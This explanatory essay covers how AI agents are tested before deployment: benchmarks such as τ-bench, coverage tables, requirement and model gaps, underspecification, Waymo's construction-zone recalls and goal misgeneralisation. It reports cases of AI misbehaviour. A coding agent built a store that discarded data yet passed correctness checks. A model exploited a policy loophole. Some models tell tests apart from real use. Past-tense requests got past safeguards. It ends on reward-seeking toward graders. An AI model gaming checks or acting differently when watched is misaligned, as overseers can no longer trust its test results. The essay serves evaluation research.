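# Testing AI systems before deployment with incomplete test environments and few staff

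## What a test environment is and why a passed test can mislead

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff try it on inputs they have chosen and judge from the results how it will behave with real users. These inputs always leave some cases out. Users make requests that the staff didn't write down, software breaks in ways they didn't simulate, and the people who could add the missing cases are usually few and busy. The staff's judgment therefore depends heavily on inferring how the system will handle untested inputs from how it handled the tested ones.

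An agent here is a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more of it) with access to tools, which are functions in other software that it can call. One example is a customer-service agent for an online shop, which can look up orders, cancel or change orders that have not shipped, and arrange returns and exchanges. A written policy limits what it may do. For instance, it must get the customer's confirmation before it starts a return.

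*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a published set of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule, for almost exactly this agent. Its retail half has 500 invented customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer from a private instruction, such as to return a water bottle and ask about exchanging a pet bed. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the order database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

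A test environment is the set of inputs, simulated users, tools, data and permissions with which staff try a system before release. A simulated user is a model that plays the part of a person, such as a customer. A mocked tool answers an agent's calls with invented results and leaves real systems untouched, so a mistaken refund loses no money. An automated grader is a model or program that labels outputs as acceptable or as failures; τ-bench does this by comparing databases. Staff who have records of real conversations can also use replay, which means giving a new model the opening of a past conversation and studying its answer. The training environment, by contrast, is the data, tasks and simulated worlds in which the system learned its behaviour.

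The shop cares about the operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, tools, places and circumstances in which the agent is meant to work. Fidelity is how closely a simulated environment reproduces whatever in the real one affects the agent's behaviour. An edge case is a rare input or combination of circumstances that the agent must still handle acceptably, such as a customer returning half of a gift that someone else paid for with two cards. Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions that the tests exercise, and it has no meaning until somebody states the set. If the tests call all 15 tools but every customer in them writes English, and the shop serves four languages, the tests cover 100% of the tools and 25% of the languages.

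### Four reasons for a misleading pass

Even if the agent passes all 115 tasks, it can still fail in the shop. The tests may have left out some condition, the mix of inputs may be different, the agent may handle far more inputs than it did in the test, or the requirement may have been incomplete. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

The simplest way a passed test can mislead is by omitting a condition that occurs in real use. The tools in τ-bench are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. A real order system sometimes times out halfway through a return and leaves the agent unsure whether the refund went through. This never happens in τ-bench, so repeating its 115 tasks can't show how an agent would handle it.

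The mix of inputs can mislead even when every kind of input is in the tests. A difference between the mix in training or testing and the mix in use is a distribution shift. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people and kept the agent and the tasks the same. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's turns and 1.0% of those from GPT-4o, one of the 31 models they tried as simulated users. Polite turns went the other way, 15.3% against 49.0%. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. (The people were paid volunteers playing a role. Customers with their own money at stake may be further still from the simulation.)

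An agent's success rate also depends on who its customers are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 18 of the retail tasks, an agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At those rates, the agent would average about 49.5% with a test panel made up of nine Standard American English speakers for every speaker of African American Vernacular English, but 45% in a shop whose customers are split evenly between the two groups.

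Tests also cover far fewer conversations than a deployed agent may handle. Yao and colleagues had in mind agents that handle millions of conversations. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has roughly a 1% chance of showing up in 115 tests but will occur about 100 times in a million conversations. Repetition matters for more common faults too. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but the chance that it succeeded on all of eight attempts at the same task was only about 25%. Those scores are from 2024, and other models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, but even an agent that gets a task right nine times in ten has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row.

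An incomplete requirement is a different kind of problem, because the test can work as designed and still produce the wrong result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by starting a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass, since the final database would be correct. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated 33% of the officially successful conversations as failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the official failures as successes.

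Written policies have gaps too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole that served the customer better. The company's safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes one such loophole. The airline's policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets, but it allowed cabin upgrades and changes to upgraded tickets. The model upgraded the ticket and then changed it, where the grader expected a refusal. Whether this was a failure depends on what the airline wanted, which the policy didn't make clear. The behaviour stopped once Anthropic's testers reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change.

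*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports gaps in both the airline and retail rules of this family of benchmarks, but the gaps hurt only the airline scores. *PolicyBank* (2026) covers the opposite mistake, a general prohibition that omits exceptions the business would accept, so an agent that follows the rule refuses legitimate customer requests.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

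*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort these failures. The paper is about AI agents that produce software, but its scheme also applies here. Developers start with stated requirements, R, and a model of the environment, M, which here means a set of assumptions about the conditions of use, not a language model. An evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts or rejects a system by checking it against R under M. This procedure does not include the intent of the people responsible, I, or the real world, W. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

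The main example in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) is a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, called the key, and returns it on request. The researchers had coding agents write such stores and make them faster. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. The benchmark used a formula to generate each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent's new store kept a 16-byte seed for each key, discarded the value, and used the formula to recompute it on every read. The recomputed values were correct, so the store passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found the trick.

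Krentsel and colleagues see both gaps in this. The requirement gap is that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The model gap is that the benchmark used predictable values, while real ones are arbitrary.

A machine-checked proof could also miss the trick store's flaw. Such a proof is a mathematical argument, verified step by step by a program, that a system satisfies R in every situation M allows. Suppose R is "a read returns the last value written" and M contains only values that come from the formula. A prover could correctly certify that the trick store satisfies R throughout M, and the store would still lose its first real customer's data. Proof can close a third gap, which arises when a system violates R in a situation that M allows but the tests don't cover. The shop's problem of scale is largely of this kind, while its missing timeouts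 and unrepresentative customers belong to the model gap and its leaky policy belongs to the requirement gap.

The example does not fit the framework exactly, since a better workload alone would have exposed this cheat. If M had contained arbitrary 100-byte values, the trick would have failed under the old R, because 16 bytes cannot encode every possible 100-byte value. But a better workload would not have supplied the rest of the unwritten requirement, such as that values survive a restart. Liu and colleagues recommend both random values that the coding agent cannot predict and checks such as restarting the store and reading the data back.

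Krentsel and colleagues accept that both gaps can close in a small enough world. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and anyone can state the right answer for each, though deciding how hot the chip may run would take further work. For systems in an open and changing world, they argue that nobody can certify that either gap is closed. Checking that M omits nothing important would take a complete description of W, and any such description is just another M. Intent is also hard to state completely, because people often find out what they want only when they see a case. For example, a shop may realise that large refunds need human approval only when its agent processes the first four-figure one. The argument is one of principle, illustrated by a handful of incidents, and it rules out certificates of completeness while leaving room to make the gaps much smaller.

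### Equal scores, different behaviour

A passed test can also mislead because of the trained system itself, not only because of what people wrote down or simulated. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The score then gives developers no reason to prefer one of these models, and some arbitrary detail of training determines which one they get.

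An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.3 a day, as does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But under the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. With other pairs of values, D'Amour and colleagues got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

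They then looked for the same thing in real systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets, among other things, the starting point of training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

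The team also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a fifth type, not used in training, than on the standard test. Two models whose probability estimates were about equally trustworthy on the familiar cameras differed markedly in trustworthiness on the fifth. The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but sample size would not easily explain the difference in spread (p = 0.007).

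The spread among the copies matters more here than the drop in their performance. Some copies got much worse than others under the new conditions, whereas we would expect them all to get worse together if the conditions were merely harder. A team that had measured one copy therefore would not know how the rest behaved. For the shop, this means that if staff retrain an agent overnight, it may handle a timeout differently from yesterday's version even if it passes the same 115 tasks in the morning. The experiments used image classifiers, medical models and language models that are small by present standards, so the numbers do not transfer to a modern agent, but the mechanism does not depend on images.

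More recent evidence on language models supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. (Krentsel and colleagues use the same term for the narrow gap that a proof can close.) According to the review, some benchmarks measure something other than the ability they name, as when a model finds shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, while others measure the ability properly but give results that do not carry over to real users. Testers also cannot list every failure in advance. For example, researchers got past the safeguards of some models by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test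 results even weaker evidence of how they will behave once deployed.

Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that is directly relevant to customer service, where a shop would want a friendlier agent. Researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. The researchers made this change on purpose, so the experiment does not establish how often ordinary updates cause this kind of damage. The review also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in some of which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

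### When training and testing omit the same condition

D'Amour and colleagues could measure how much the ten models disagreed on the fifth camera only because they tested the models on 287 photographs from it. The training data included no photographs from that camera. Without the test photographs, the ten models would have looked equally good, and a clinic with that camera would have received one of them more or less at random.

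The same goes for the shop. Suppose one conversation in 200 concerns an order paid for partly with a gift card. If training includes such orders and the tests do not, the agent has probably learned to handle them sensibly, though nobody has checked. If the tests include them and training does not, staff will see any failure before release and can add training examples. If both leave them out, the agent has not been trained to handle these orders, and staff won't find that out from the tests. It may still do the right thing, since models often generalise reasonably well to new cases, but nobody chose that behaviour and the next version may behave differently. At 20,000 conversations a day, 100 customers a day would encounter this untested behaviour, even though the agent had passed all 115 tests. A staged release gives a system to a growing share of users, with stated conditions for continuing,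 stopping or withdrawing it. At a 1% share, it would cut the number to about one customer a day.

This double omission is probably more common than it sounds. If training and testing each missed a tenth of the relevant conditions independently, both would miss only one condition in a hundred. But if a team builds both environments from one list, they miss the same tenth. Adding reviewers does little to help if they work from that list too. Krentsel and colleagues point out that more automated reviewers can examine a system more thoroughly against the stated requirements and assumptions, but add no evidence that those are the right ones. The team has to learn about the gift-card order from another source, such as a complaint, a refund log, or a clerk who remembers dealing with one.

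## Writing down the conditions the system will meet

Before the shop can test the gift-card order, somebody has to write it down, along with everything else the agent is likely to meet. A description of the operating conditions usually starts with the permitted uses. The shop could state these in one sentence: the agent may look up, cancel, change, return or exchange an order for the customer who placed it. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed worksheet, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University. People who know the work fill in the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad) and the measures of success. Users include indirect ones, which at the shop might mean the warehouse worker who has to deal with a parcel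 sent back by mistake.

The worksheet describes the job well, but it has no entry of its own for a slow database or a courier strike. Staff therefore also list the factors that can vary from one conversation to the next and give each a few values. For the shop, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Customer | first-time, regular, business buyer, someone acting for the account holder |
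| Request | cancellation, change, return, exchange |
| Manner | brief, long-winded, angry, changes their mind halfway |
| Language | English, Spanish, French, Polish |
| Payment | card, gift card, part card and part gift card, instalments |
| Order status | not shipped, in transit, delivered, partly delivered |
| Order record | complete, address missing, duplicated, out of date |
| Tool state | working, slow, times out before acting, times out after acting |
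| Timing | well inside the return window, last day, one day late, months late |
| Outside event | none, courier strike, product recall, sale weekend |

The values matter as much as the factors. "Times out" would be too coarse a value, because if the refund went through before the timeout, an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice.

The next conditions to write down are the forbidden actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) includes these in an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how much it may do without asking. The paper's example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell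 a customer that it has reported them. Each prohibition should lead to at least one test that gives the agent a reason to break it. For example, a test customer could ask whether they have been reported, because without that question the test doesn't show that the agent can keep a report secret.

Finally, staff record which conditions they have left out, why, and what the agent should do if it meets them anyway. The shop may decide not to test Italian and to have the agent pass Italian messages to a clerk. That handover needs its own test, because it works only if the agent detects that a message is in Italian. Engineers of driverless cars call the conditions in which a car is permitted to drive itself the operational design domain. A car outside those conditions is supposed to hand over control or stop safely.

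### Covering the combinations

Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per test, running them all would take about two years. Pairwise testing requires only that every two values from different factors appear together in at least one test. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover.

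A smaller case shows how this works. Take three factors with two values each, which give eight combinations and 12 pairs of values. Four tests cover all 12 pairs:

| Test | Payment | Tool | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | card | works | English |
| 2 | card | times out | Spanish |
| 3 | gift card | works | Spanish |
| 4 | gift card | times out | English |

For the full list, a program can build the tests greedily. It looks for the combination that covers the most remaining pairs, and repeats until all 720 are covered. Each test covers 45 pairs, so the set needs at least 720/45 = 16 tests. In practice, tests cover some of the same pairs, and such programs end up with around 30. Staff also have to tell the program which pairs are impossible (an order that has not shipped cannot be months past its return window), or it will waste tests on them.

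Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three values combine. In the small table, all four tests pass if the agent fails only when a Spanish-speaking customer paid by gift card and the tool times out. Testers can instead require every combination of three values. The ten factors have 7,680 such combinations, which take at least 64 tests to cover and in practice more than 100. Thirty pairwise tests cover at most 3,600 of them, or 47%. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 256 tests.

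How far to go depends on how many factors it usually takes to cause a failure. For ordinary software, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six. This makes sense for handwritten code, where a fault often sits in a branch such as "if the customer paid by gift card and the order is partly delivered", and programmers rarely write branches with seven conditions.

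A language model has no such branches for requests and payments. Its answer depends on all the words in the conversation at once, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to involve only a few of the factors staff listed. The values are also less uniform than in ordinary software. A conventional program treats most gift cards alike, but "angry" covers an unlimited number of different messages. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent served two groups of English speakers unequally well, yet both would count as "English" in the shop's table. Each of the 30 tests also needs several runs, because an agent's results vary between attempts.

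Pairwise testing is still useful for agents. It takes little effort and avoids a set of tests in which, for example, every timeout happens to an English speaker with a credit card. But covering all pairs is weaker evidence that an agent works than that a payroll program does. The tests also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they give a courier strike as much weight as an ordinary day.

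### Why a list cannot measure what it omits

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as its designers specified and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through methods such as long drives on public roads, randomised simulation and automated search, and can then handle any they find in the same way as the known ones.

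Coverage figures do not measure the size of the unknown hazardous group, which everybody would like to know before release. Suppose the shop's tests cover all 720 pairs, and then a clerk mentions that some customers write from a shared family account. Staff add account type as an eleventh factor with four values, which raises the number of pairs to 880. The old tests all used ordinary accounts, so they cover only 40 of the 160 new pairs. Coverage falls from 100% to 86%, even though the agent has not changed.

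Two lists made separately can give a rough estimate of how many problems are missing from both. Suppose a clerk and an engineer each write down the problems they know of, without consulting each other. The clerk lists 40 and the engineer lists 30, including 24 of the clerk's 40, or 60%. If the engineer has also found 60% of all problems, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together name 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate is usually too low, because both people tend to notice the common problems and overlook the same obscure ones. It also leaves out anything that has never happened at the shop.

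### From uses to scenarios

Somebody has to turn a combination of factors, such as "angry, partly delivered, gift card", into a test case with a named customer, an order and a complaint. Researchers have recently tried several ways of doing this without writing every case by hand.

In Choong and colleagues' method, experts in US financial services described six uses of AI, including writing credit memos, filing reports of suspicious activity and supporting an internal call centre. A language model then expanded these into 107 scenarios, about 18 for each use, in three stages, and people reviewed its work after each stage. The model first wrote the scenario titles and descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally the full narrative and the purpose of the evaluation. The reviews should catch scenarios that no bank would recognise, but reviewers may not notice when a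 scenario is missing. The scenarios are preparation for later evaluations, so it is not yet known whether they expose more failures than a simpler list would.

Tuan and Sanyal start from the rules instead, using an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, regulations and measures. For each regulation, their method produces at least one test case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule has a threshold, such as the $10,000 at which US banks must report a cash transaction, the method adds cases just above and just below it.

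They tried this in a pilot with 1,800 scenarios across four industries in the United States and Vietnam, and counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios tested. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3%, against 33.1% for the common method of combining invented personas with types of request. But the ontology's advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot is therefore decent evidence against relying on personas, but weak evidence that building an ontology is worth the effort. Even the best method left more than half of the requirements untested, although the researchers had withheld 30% of the ontology from the generator to keep the comparison fair.

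Their best argument for detailed lists may be an incident at a Vietnamese bank. An agent there was checking new customers against a United Nations sanctions list in shadow mode, running alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Almost anybody would have listed "customer name" as a factor, but probably not "name whose accents change in conversion".

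The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea also ran agents through their scenarios. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how they chose scenarios in an earlier round of testing. They surveyed common uses of agents, settled on customer service, office work and personal errands, and picked typical tasks within each. They wanted to see whether agents leak sensitive information during routine work, with no attacker involved.

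Baek, Noh and colleagues report the full exercise, from June 2026, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. It had 12 tasks. In one, an assistant schedules a meeting with another company and sends round a summary of the last meeting, but the notes also mention that the assistant's employer is considering suing that company. In another, a pushy customer whose laptop is late demands the supplier's name and prices. The institutes included irrelevant files and records, like those in a real office, so the agent had to decide what to read and what to pass on. For each task they wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety, and a language model graded the runs against them. Each institute built its own version of all 12 tasks and ran three agents ten times on each, for 720 runs in total.

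The agents met between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute, but only 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. In Singapore's version of the late laptop task, two of the agents did everything the task required in every run, but none of those runs was fully safe, while the third agent leaked nothing. A test that checked only whether the customer got an answer would have ranked the three agents almost in reverse order.

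The earlier round had three kinds of risk: failing to recognise sensitive data, sending it to the wrong audience and breaking a data policy. After reading what the agents did in the tests, the institutes added two more, handling more data than the task needs and going into systems outside the task.

A condition on the list can also go untested. If an agent never sends an email, for example, testers can't check whether the email would have leaked anything. Baek and colleagues left such criteria out of the safety score and counted them separately. For one agent on the Korean tasks in Korea's environment, these criteria made up 19% of the safety criteria. The same written task can also become a different test in another environment. One agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of its runs on the Singapore tasks in Singapore's environment but in 35% in Korea's, even though the institutes had designed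 the tasks together. A scenario description therefore needs to include the tools, the limits on a run and the simulated user's instructions so that others can repeat the test.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with one condition, construction zones, several times in 2026. Waymo described the first months of the problem in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.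 A software update was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards and slow down near them. Freeway service began to return on June 25.

Closed-lane incidents happened again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

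On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on November 17 and covered driverless testing as well as commercial service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel.

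Two more recalls followed on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the second to a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals by November 6. As of November 30, its only fix for the closed lanes was to keep its cars off freeways, in effect narrowing the operating conditions to fit the system. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and California has given no date for lifting the ban.

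By November, Waymo had certainly identified the condition in broad terms, since it had described it to a federal regulator in July and shipped software to deal with it. It is less clear whether Waymo had listed the condition in April, because the filing covers what the cars did but not what the company had tested beforehand. It would be surprising if a driverless-car company had not listed road works, but the filing does not show whether Waymo had.

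"Known and mishandled" fits the later events best. Waymo attributed the May entries to cars that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Giving too much weight to another hazard requires a closure and that hazard to occur together, and pairwise testing would have included both in at least one test. School buses may show a similar pattern. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are asking whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

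But "freeway closure" covers many situations, and recognising a ramp sign in Phoenix is different from recognising a row of cones in the Bay Area. Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances" without saying publicly what they were, so the autumn closures may have had layouts that nobody had listed. It is even harder to tell whether the police traffic break fits a listed condition. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but Waymo doesn't mention patrol cars slowing traffic on an open road in its filing.

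An outsider would need to know which closure scenarios Waymo tested before June 25, and the results, to decide between these explanations. If the autumn layouts were missing, the list was too coarse. If they were included and the software passed, the simulation probably didn't match real road conditions closely enough. If they were included and the software failed, Waymo resumed service knowing about the problem.

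## Widening the training environment

Developers can use the conditions on the shop's list in training as well as in the tests. This matters because an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow training environment without any of its scores dropping.

Suppose the shop trains its agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each practice task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose also that the software that writes the practice tasks always has the customer return their most recent order. An agent that looks for the order the customer describes and an agent that always returns the latest order would both earn full reward on every task. Training therefore doesn't favour either, and the shop will probably get whichever is easier to learn. If the same software writes the tests, both agents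 pass those too. The difference appears only after release, when a customer asks to return a coat they bought in March and the agent returns the shoes they bought last week.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places within the player's reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

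They call this goal misgeneralisation: in new conditions, a system still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than what the reward measured. If the agent had lost its capability, the player would have died or got stuck. A faulty reward is a different problem. The key-value store that discarded its data scored well because its benchmark was flawed. The coin, however, was the right thing to reward, so no correction to the scoring would have helped.

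An average score can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The baseline scored this high because a player who heads right will often run into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

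It is also hard to work out what such an agent has learned instead. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Anyone who looked only at the critic might have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times.

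The failure can occur even when only the proportions of familiar objects change. In another of their games, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

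A little variety in training can help a lot. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent became much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. As a rough calculation, if an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of the levels where the coin has been moved, and an agent that looks for the coin always gets it, then moving 2% of the coins makes their average scores differ by 0.02 × 45, or 0.9 percentage points. Over millions of moves, a difference that small can still affect what the agent learns. But in a test with the same mix, the two agents would score 99.1% and 100%, and staff could easily dismiss the gap as noise unless they reported the moved-coin levels separately.

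The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a replication of the experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

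### Ways to widen training, and what they assume

In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a random seed, so developers can make as many as they like. The original CoinRun paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), used this method to measure how many training levels an agent needs before it plays new levels as well as those it trained on. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. In Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues published in 2019, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in some games.

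Those numbers are for new levels from the same generator. The method works only if the program varies whatever will vary in use. Langosco and colleagues' levels were also procedurally generated, but the program varied the obstacles and kept the coin at the end, so adding more levels would not have moved it. Similarly, the shop could generate a million practice conversations in which every customer returns their latest order, without including a single return of an older one.

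Domain randomisation applies the same idea to a simulator's settings. For each practice run, the simulator draws quantities such as friction, weight or delay from ranges that developers hope include the real values. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another. In ten trials on the real hand, the median was 13 successes in a row with randomised training and zero without it. For a shop, developers might vary how slowly the order system responds, how often it fails and how it words its error messages.

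Training across ranges of values assumes that every range includes the true value. If developers set ranges for ten quantities, and each independently has a 95% chance of including the true value, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten do. The method also assumes that the simulator can produce the kinds of events the agent will face after deployment. A simulator that varies delays between zero and 30 seconds will never produce a refund that goes through despite an error message, unless somebody has programmed that. Very wide ranges are more likely to include the true values, but the agent may then adapt to unrealistic conditions. For example, if a third of practice refunds time out, it may learn to check every refund twice, even if only one in a thousand times out in the real shop.

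Cases from past incidents are known to be possible, but staff still have to decide what general failure each one represents. Suppose the agent refunded a whole purchase to a customer's bank card when the customer had paid half of it by gift card. Developers could add that one conversation to training, or write 200 variants with other amounts, languages and order states. The agent is more likely to learn the general rule from the variants, but developers who rely on them still assume that the next failure will resemble the last one. Waymo's June update, for example, did not keep its cars out of closed lanes in the autumn. Incident records are also skewed towards failures that somebody reports, and customers seldom report receiving too much money.

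### Training environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents now practise in settings that resemble a shop much more than a platform game does. Several start-ups are building replicas of Amazon and Gmail for them, according to a news story listed in Gwern's *‘RL scaling’ directory*. Developers also have language models write environments. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model describes 1,827 such environments with 4,417 tasks, about 2.4 each, alongside tens of thousands of coding and search tasks.

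The DeepSeek team tested whether this practice carried over to unfamiliar tools. After reinforcement learning in the invented environments alone, the model did better on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on two other tool-use benchmarks. None of the tools in those benchmarks had appeared in training. A related version of the model, whose reinforcement learning covered only coding and search, did not improve on these benchmarks. This is good evidence that the kind of practice matters, but it doesn't show whether 2,000 environments are better than 200, because the two versions differed in both what they practised and how many environments they had.

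Good conduct, like skill, may carry over beyond the tasks used in training. OpenAI added a small share of tasks that reward beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning mix. It found improvements well beyond the added tasks when it compared the result with models that had the same starting point and computing power. A small share of the right cases also had a wide effect in CoinRun.

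It is less clear how easily other developers could repeat this, since OpenAI has not published the details of its data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to do so in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using open models and their own practice tasks. After only 100 training steps of 512 attempts each, GPT-OSS-20B behaved better in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

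### The case that variety favours reward-seeking

More variety in training seems helpful if developers have the resources for it. The main argument that it could backfire concerns reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that forms a picture of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a partly trained model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

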